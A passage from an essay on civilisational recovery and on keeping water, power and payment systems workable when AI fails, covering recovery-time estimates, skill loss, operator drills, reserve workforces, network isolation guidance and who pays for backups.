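Rodriguez has made one of the few attempts to put numbers on recovery. She drafted it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. She considers a very bad case, in which survivors lose both industry and farming and have to live by hunting and gathering.

Rodriguez expects farming to return quickly if the climate allows, because people invented it independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is much harder to judge how soon another would follow. Some historians think ancient Rome or eleventh-century China came close to one, while others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. She guesses that a farming society would take 10,000 years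 on average to industrialise, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average might be 90,000 years.

Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, so she multiplies the speed of recovery by a factor for each:

| Influence on recovery | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, minus used-up natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
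| Knowledge from books and old equipment | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions and values that favour invention | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster than the first time, which gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic one of 1,000 to 33,000. Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. The other factors alone would make recovery between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time.

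She then compares these times with the chance that a natural disaster kills everyone first. If recovery takes m years on average and the risk of extinction is r per year, and both chances stay constant over time, the chance that recovery comes first is

1 / (1 + mr).

If recovery takes 30,000 years on average and the extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 per year, the chance of recovering before extinction is about 97%. Her shortest recovery times raise it to 99.99%. With a more cautious extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 per year and a 30,000-year average, it falls to 32%.

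These odds can't settle whether a collapse would be permanent, because they are based on the assumption that people will eventually reinvent industry unless they die out first. That excludes the possibility that something blocks industry for good. Rodriguez does discuss some possible obstacles. For example, survivors who can barely feed themselves may refuse to risk a harvest on a new method, and so stay poor. She also came to think long stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had in the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for a very long time.

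Fuel is another possible barrier. According to A Happier World, MacAskill worries that easily accessible coal is disappearing, which could leave survivors without the energy to industrialise. Rodriguez is less worried, because a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850, and people could also make charcoal from wood. But the American mine uses enormous machines, and survivors would have to start with much simpler ones. Rodriguez accepts that there might not be enough resources to rebuild many times. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* cites an argument that rebuilding even once would be very difficult and that each later time could be harder.

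MacAskill nevertheless thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. That would leave about 80 million people, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, with tools and knowledge that nobody had then. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection on past societies, considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but can't rule it out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the rebuilt world, since they could be worse than today's. The loss of working courts might therefore be permanent even in a society that rebuilt its waterworks.

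Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Rodriguez thanks MacAskill for guidance and says she drew heavily on conversations with Belfield.

If the AI failed, most people would still be alive at first, and the buildings, roads and machines would remain, which is a far better start than losing 99% of the population. But Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who ran the old systems has died. After a generation of delegating work to AI, a society would already be close to that point on the day the AI failed. Its people might still have the scientific method and a good general education, unless they had also left science and education to the AI.

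### Books, surviving AI and less automated places

Books would help most with general principles. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, of which about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Survivors could use them to learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry, which early farmers had to do without. She doubts they could learn all the tacit knowledge in fields such as medicine from books. Books would also be less useful for repairing a particular waterworks, especially if AI had designed its latest equipment and the only instructions were on a server that no longer worked. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, considers archives useful but less important than recovery efforts led by governments, because individuals lack the resources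 to rebuild.

Some AI might survive the failure of the large services. Certain language models are small enough to run offline on a laptop, which a solar panel can power. A former office worker could describe a seized pump to such a model and get advice in plain language, which is much easier than finding the right page in a library. Rodriguez's estimates don't include this possibility, and nobody seems to have tested how much it would help.

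The model might also be wrong, and users who had never done the work would struggle to notice. They could test advice about a pump fairly safely, but a mistake about the dose of a disinfectant could poison people. Laptops wear out, and survivors could not make new chips for a long time, so this help might last only about a decade. In Park's equations, an AI that teaches people raises ε, while one that just gives them answers keeps D high. In Bastani's experiment, pupils whose AI tutor gave only hints did as well as they would have without AI, which suggests that survivors should use the laptop as a teacher while it still works.

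Regions that had automated less would probably be the best protection against a permanent loss, because they would still have people who could do the work and show others how. Luisa Rodriguez found that catastrophes often leave some regions largely unaffected (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). In Park's simulation, differences between people also limit the loss of capability, because some people delegate little and stay skilled. Park's equations, which treat everyone as average, predict a loss 46 to 152% greater.

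These regions would have only some of the skills that others had lost. Farmers who work with oxen could teach people to grow food without diesel, but not to build a large transformer. A town with a thirty-year-old waterworks would be more useful to its neighbours, since its operators would understand pumps and chlorine and could probably get a simplified version of a modern plant running. But the town would need to have kept its old plant and be able to spare the operators, who would need to be able to travel. If AI becomes cheap enough for poor and remote places to adopt it at the same time as everyone else, they will lose their skills in the same generation.

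## How can a society use AI and still be able to run without it?

A region that never automated its waterworks keeps the skills to run them by hand without having to plan for it. A region that has automated can keep those skills too, but somebody has to pay for operators to practise and for equipment that stands idle most of the time. An attack on American water systems in July 2026 gives some idea of what that money buys.

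On 26 and 27 July, hackers broke into the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) explains that in such attacks, hackers reached controllers that utilities had left open to the internet, then locked operators out by changing passwords and network addresses. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the well and treatment plant shut down. Staff took about 90 minutes to get the plant running under manual control, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems*. The city of Plymouth disconnected the affected equipment at two water towers and several pumping stations and ran it by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the utilities kept running by switching to manual operation.

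Some utilities fared worse. By 30 July, water companies in at least seven states had reported attacks. Some had told customers to boil their water or had been running their systems by hand for a sustained period, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*. The FBI also received reports of flooding and lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

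These attacks are good evidence that staff can run a small plant by hand if they still understand how it works. But the attacks disabled ordinary controllers, not AI, and many of the operators had probably run their plants by hand before. No one knows whether people who had only supervised an AI system could have restarted Braham's plant in 90 minutes.

### Keeping people in practice

Aviation has the most developed rules for keeping people in practice alongside automation. In 2013, the American regulator, the FAA, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It also adopted a rule, fully in force since 2019, that makes airline pilots practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, recovery from a stall and flying with unreliable speed readings. Airlines pay for this training and ultimately pass the cost on to their passengers. Because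 the rule covers every American airline, none can undercut its rivals by skipping it.

The advice to fly by hand on ordinary flights had less force. Government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA did not know how often pilots followed it. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. This suggests that the system as a whole works, but they did not compare these pilots with others who had stopped practising.

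A hospital could copy the rule by switching off the AI in its colonoscopy rooms one day in five. It would then lose a fifth of whatever benefit the AI brings, and doctors would miss growths in some patients that the AI would have caught. With X-rays, the radiologist can instead record a finding before seeing the AI's answer. The patient still benefits from both, but the hospital loses much of the time the AI would have saved. Nobody knows how much practice is enough, but in the simulation by Park and colleagues, reserving a fifth of tasks for people did not preserve most of their skill.

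An organisation that has dropped a skill can sometimes bring it back. Navigators can work out a ship's position from the stars, using a sextant to measure their angles above the horizon, an accurate clock and an almanac. The US Navy wound down its teaching of this method between the late 1990s and 2006, because satellites gave a position to within metres. It resumed the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for cadets at the Naval Academy in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites.

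The Navy could revive celestial navigation easily because other people had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, because the Coast Guard required it in the licence examination for merchant officers. Publishers still printed almanacs, and a sextant works without a supplier's server. But a good navigator can fix a ship's position only to within a mile or two, which is enough in mid-ocean but not in a harbour, and the cadets' first course included only a few hours of celestial navigation. Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, took much longer to recover because no other institution was still making it. A government that may later need to revive a skill should therefore make sure that at least one school still teaches it and at least one examination still tests it.

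In November 2026, RAND proposed a reserve of critical workers, such as electricity dispatchers and water-treatment operators, modelled on the National Guard, whose part-time soldiers keep up their skills in peacetime. Governments would fund training places, pay experienced workers to stay, and have them write down their procedures. Reservists would requalify periodically and run automated systems by hand in drills. RAND suggests that states and cities start with pilot schemes, which would first identify the tasks each critical function depends on and the skills those tasks require.

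The proposal is also meant to keep beginners entering these professions. Students are reluctant to spend years and thousands of dollars training for a job they expect AI to take, even if that happens much later than they think. RAND gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, advice that still looks premature ten years later. With a long-term promise to keep people in certain roles, students could train for those roles expecting the jobs to exist.

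RAND gives no costs. If a country paid 200 reservists $500 a day to practise restarting its grid for 15 days a year, their wages would come to $1.5 million a year. Simulators and instructors would probably cost more. The reservists would also have to practise on the plant's current equipment, so its owner would have to let them in and let them handle it. A reserve of retired operators would be the quickest to set up, but its members would eventually grow too old to serve, so over a generation, places to train new operators matter more than the list of people to call out.

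### Equipment that can run alone

Practice is of little use if the plant won't run without its outside connections. *CI Fortify* (2025), from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, asks operators of essential services to be able to disconnect their vital control systems from all other networks for three months and keep the service going. They should also be able to prove they could rebuild those systems from offline copies.

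A follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with American, British and Canadian agencies, describes how an imaginary electricity company might isolate its vital systems in stages. The company first stops employees from reaching the controls from home, then stops remote access from within its own buildings. Next it cuts all links between its offices and its control systems, then the less important links to other companies' controls. Finally it isolates the vital systems completely. Managers decide in advance what would trigger each step.

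Control systems are hard to isolate because they tend to rely on small services from other systems. The control room may get the correct time from the office network, or use it to check staff passwords. Repairs can also have hidden dependencies. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns of recovery procedures that need a licensing server, which may be unavailable in the crisis that makes recovery necessary. The Australian guidance doesn't estimate the cost of removing such dependencies, and says that companies with widely scattered sites may never achieve complete isolation.

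When a plant disconnects from outside networks, it loses access to any AI system that runs on the supplier's servers. An AI system on the plant's own computers keeps working, so disconnecting protects the plant against a remote attack or the supplier's bankruptcy, but not against a fault in the AI.

Buying a second system from a different supplier gives some protection if the first one fails, although less than one might hope. The Space Shuttle carried four computers running the same program and a fifth running a program written by another company, in case the first program had a mistake in it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance, because programmers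 find the same things difficult. Language models may well be even more likely to fail together, since their developers train them on much of the same text. A water company with AI controllers from two rival firms is better protected against one firm's bankruptcy than against a situation that neither model's training covered.

For electricity, the hardest part of a fallback is restarting the grid after a total shutdown, which engineers call a black start. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to start up. Engineers therefore begin with a station that doesn't, such as a hydroelectric dam with its own diesel generator, and use it to power a line to a larger station. They then reconnect customers a block at a time, because connecting too many at once would lower the grid's frequency and shut the generators down again. When several separately powered areas are running steadily,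 engineers match their frequencies and join them.

By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a blackout, and all of it within five days. It pays power stations to be ready to restart the grid and recovers the money through electricity bills. American rules require each station that can start without power from the grid to be tested at least once every three years. No country shuts down its whole grid for practice, so engineers test parts of it and simulate the rest. The most realistic rehearsal so far may be a 2018 exercise that DARPA, the American military research agency, held on Plum Island, off Long Island. Engineers had to restart a small isolated grid while a team of friendly hackers kept attacking it.

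The best real evidence that a grid can fall back on manual control comes from Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored everyone's power within about six hours. This worked because the switches still had handles and the companies still employed people who knew where to go. A distributor missing either the handles or the staff would have had to wait for engineers to repair the control system, which took far longer.

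### Two weeks without AI

Suppose the imaginary waterworks serves 20,000 people, who normally use 6 million litres a day. It wants to show that it could supply them for two weeks without its AI. Its managers first have to decide the minimum service they must provide. The Australian guidance tells operators to list the customers that other essential services depend on and set a target for them. PCAST's *Cyber Physical Resilience*, a report by the American president's science advisers, proposed similar national targets, called minimum viable delivery objectives. The managers settle on 3 million litres a day, which would require people to stop watering their gardens. The hospital would be supplied first, and pressure would be kept high enough everywhere to keep groundwater out of the pipes.

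The staff may use simple automatic equipment, such as a pump that adds a fixed dose, as long as they can set and repair it themselves. They would then have to pass tests like these.

| Test | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | An examiner unplugs the AI, its supplier and the office network together, without warning | The plant is pumping safe water before the one-day tank is half empty |
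| Dosing | Operators set the chemicals by hand, in a week when the river is muddy | Every sample meets the legal limits |
| False readings | The examiner makes one screen show a wrong chlorine level | Operators catch it with a hand-held kit during the same shift |
| Staffing | The examiner picks who is absent | Two qualified people on site for all 336 hours |
| Supplies | The plant accepts no deliveries | Chemicals, fuel and test kits last 14 days |
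| Return | Engineers rebuild the AI system from offline copies | It runs correctly, and clerks have entered the paper records |

For the dosing test, an operator fills a row of beakers with river water, stirs a little more of the clumping chemical into each than into the last, and sees which clears best. The operator calculates the chlorine dose. If the water needs 2 milligrams per litre, treating 3 million litres a day takes 6 kilograms of chlorine daily. In a solution containing 120 grams of chlorine per litre, that is 50 litres a day, or 700 litres for the two weeks. The solution weakens in storage, so someone also has to check its strength.

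Keeping two people on site for 336 hours takes 672 hours of work. An operator who works four twelve-hour shifts a week can cover 96 of those hours over the two weeks, so the plant needs seven operators. If a quarter of the staff might be ill or stranded, it needs ten, plus crews to visit the pumping stations. The examiner should include some operators who joined after the AI arrived, because a team of veterans could pass every test without showing managers whether the staff could still run the plant without AI in ten years' time.

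The false reading matters because hackers have changed what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarms in related attacks, Mondaq reports. Deliveries are banned because a widespread failure would send every utility to the same suppliers at once, and the Australian guidance predicts that they would compete for fuel, chemicals and repair engineers. It also warns against disconnecting one system at a time, which is easier but may not reveal how the systems depend on each other.

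A utility could run the dosing test for a few hours every month, disconnect everything for a weekend each year, and attempt the full two weeks once every few years. To protect customers, the AI could keep calculating in the background without controlling anything, and the examiner could return control to it if the water came close to a legal limit. Even a plant that passed would fall short of what governments now recommend. Australia's target is three months, and American advice, according to Cybersecurity Dive, is to prepare for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months". Those targets cover isolation from other networks, not the loss of deliveries. Without deliveries, a plant would have to store about 4,500 litres of chlorine solution to last three months at the same dose, and much of it would be too weak by the time the operators used it.

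### Finland and Sweden

Households, shops and banks need backups, just as waterworks do, and Finland has the longest unbroken experience of organising them. Its National Emergency Supply Agency works with companies through industry groups, in which competitors plan and rehearse together. A small charge on fuel and electricity, less than one cent on a litre of petrol, pays for the agency and for stocks, including the grain reserve. Almost everybody contributes, and the agency does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money in each year's budget. In 2022, Finland also passed a law to create a backup account system so that people could still make everyday payments if their own bank's computers failed.

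Sweden let much of its civil defence lapse after the Cold War and is now rebuilding it. In 2024, it sent every household a booklet advising them how to manage at home for a week and to keep some cash in small denominations. Swedes use cash for only about a tenth of their purchases, so the advice is sensible, but cash alone may not be enough. In July 2021, a ransomware attack on an American software supplier disabled the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, and about 800 shops closed. Even customers with cash could not buy anything, because the shops had no practised way to add up and record sales on paper. The Swedish central bank has also worked with banks and card companies to let people buy food and medicine by card when the connection is down.

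Sweden has come closer than any other country to RAND's reserve. Everyone aged 16 to 70 who lives there has a duty to help in a war, and in 2024 the government reactivated a civilian form of conscription for the emergency services and the electricity supply. It can assign people who have worked in these fields to return to them. The scheme is designed for war, and its members do not train specifically for a failure of AI.

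Nobody knows how well the Nordic measures would work in a long national failure, because neither country has had one. The pandemic was a partial test for Finland, and its stockpiles did better than its emergency buying. In March 2020, it opened stores of medical equipment that it had built up over decades and that most of Europe did not have. But when the agency rushed to buy more masks, it paid for some that hospitals could not use, and it lost its chief executive as a result.

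### Who pays for a backup that nobody uses?

Manheim's software company had little reason to prevent damage that others would pay for, and a utility is in the same position with its drills. Suppose that a monthly drill, in which staff run the imaginary waterworks by hand for a day, costs an extra $24,000 a year, and that there is a 1% chance each year that the AI fails for longer than the tank lasts. Without a fallback, that failure would cost the town $5 million in illness and closed businesses. The drills therefore save an average of $50,000 a year, which is more than they cost. But if the utility would bear only $500,000 of the damage, they save it an average of only $5,000 a year, and it will cancel them.

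A widespread failure makes the gap larger. If all forty towns lose their controllers at once, nobody can send tankers, and the damage in each town might be $20 million. The practice is then worth $200,000 a year to the town, but the utility's saving may hardly change.

Small public utilities also lack money. They typically employ no specialist in protecting their control systems, according to the security company Tenable in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). The politicians in charge of them gain little from paying for one. Moira Bergin, who works for a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that it is "hard to do a ribbon cutting next to some security licenses", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

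A regulator can solve most of this by requiring the drills everywhere and letting utilities add the cost to bills. If the town has 8,000 households, $24,000 a year comes to $3 each. Nobody knows the chance of a long AI failure, so the most important estimates are also the least certain. The evidence is better for familiar disasters. *Americans are better preppers than their government*, a column by Mukunda, cites an official estimate that a dollar spent on flood protection prevents $3 to $4 of damage over 30 years, and another that federal grants for reducing disaster damage will save $6 per dollar. Engineers can use long records of floods to work out where a wall will save more than it costs. They have no such record for the loss of AI, so these ratios show only that preparation can pay for itself.

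Timing also affects the cost. In December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues urged governments and companies to adopt resilience measures while operators are still introducing AI into critical infrastructure, using practices that engineers already know from earlier technologies. They argue that changing course later may become prohibitively expensive, and that the current investment boom can cover the extra expense. This is convincing for equipment, since a hand-operated valve costs far less to install while workers are laying the pipe than after they have buried it. It applies to people too, because a utility that starts its drills this year can still ask veteran staff to run them.

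Other organisations have reached similar conclusions about priorities. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, from RAND (2026), proposes replacing the wait-and-see approach to AI policy with one whose central goal is the ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government, makes 18 similar recommendations to American politicians. The coalition represents an industry that would sell some of the remedies. The utility will still have a reason to cancel its drills unless one of these proposals leads to a rule or a subsidy.

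### When people make it worse

The objection that people may do the work less well than the machine is often correct. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and cut the flow back, and part of the core melted. Their training had taught them to worry about too much water in the system, so practising for one kind of emergency had made them worse at handling another.

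Drills tend to prepare people for failures that have already happened. When ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected, the crew stalled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the copilots had never trained in hand-flying at high altitude. Simulators now include such exercises, but regulators added them in response to accidents. A drill can even cause a disaster. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout.

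These cases are a reason to choose carefully which decisions people should be able to take over. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, defend a middle position they call bounded autonomy. They argue that AI copes well with the variation in its training data but may fail when something truly new happens. People under stress, they argue, notice less and make more mistakes, but are better than AI at working out what kind of situation they are in. They therefore match the amount of human control to the task.

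At the waterworks, a motor that overheats should switch itself off, because no person could react in time. The AI can set the routine doses while an operator watches and can take over. After contamination, the supply should stay closed until a person approves reopening it. If there isn't enough water for everyone, people have to decide who goes without, and the AI should work within the limits they set. Sharma and Pursiainen expect a plant to use several of these arrangements at once and to switch between them as conditions change.

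Sharma and Pursiainen argue for their scheme but did not test it at a real plant. The scheme's weakest point is its reliance on an operator who watches the AI and can take over, a job Bainbridge thought people could not do well. An operator who has to approve every important step may approve whatever the AI proposes, as many of the radiologists did. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulators and exercises, without which the right to override the AI would be of little use.

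Some systems are already too fast or too complicated to run by hand, so their fallback has to be a simpler machine. Nobody can balance a grid manually from one millisecond to the next, and some fighter aircraft are so unstable that no pilot could fly them without a computer. Power grids have relays that disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls below a fixed value, a crude measure that prevents a much longer blackout. The relays need no AI or network, and an engineer can test one on a bench.

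A designer who can build neither a manual fallback nor a simple automatic one can still hold enough stock to outlast the repair, or keep the old plant running at partial capacity beside the new one. The waterworks with an eight-day repair would need a much larger tank to hold enough stock. Keeping the old plant running is expensive, but it gives the operators daily practice.
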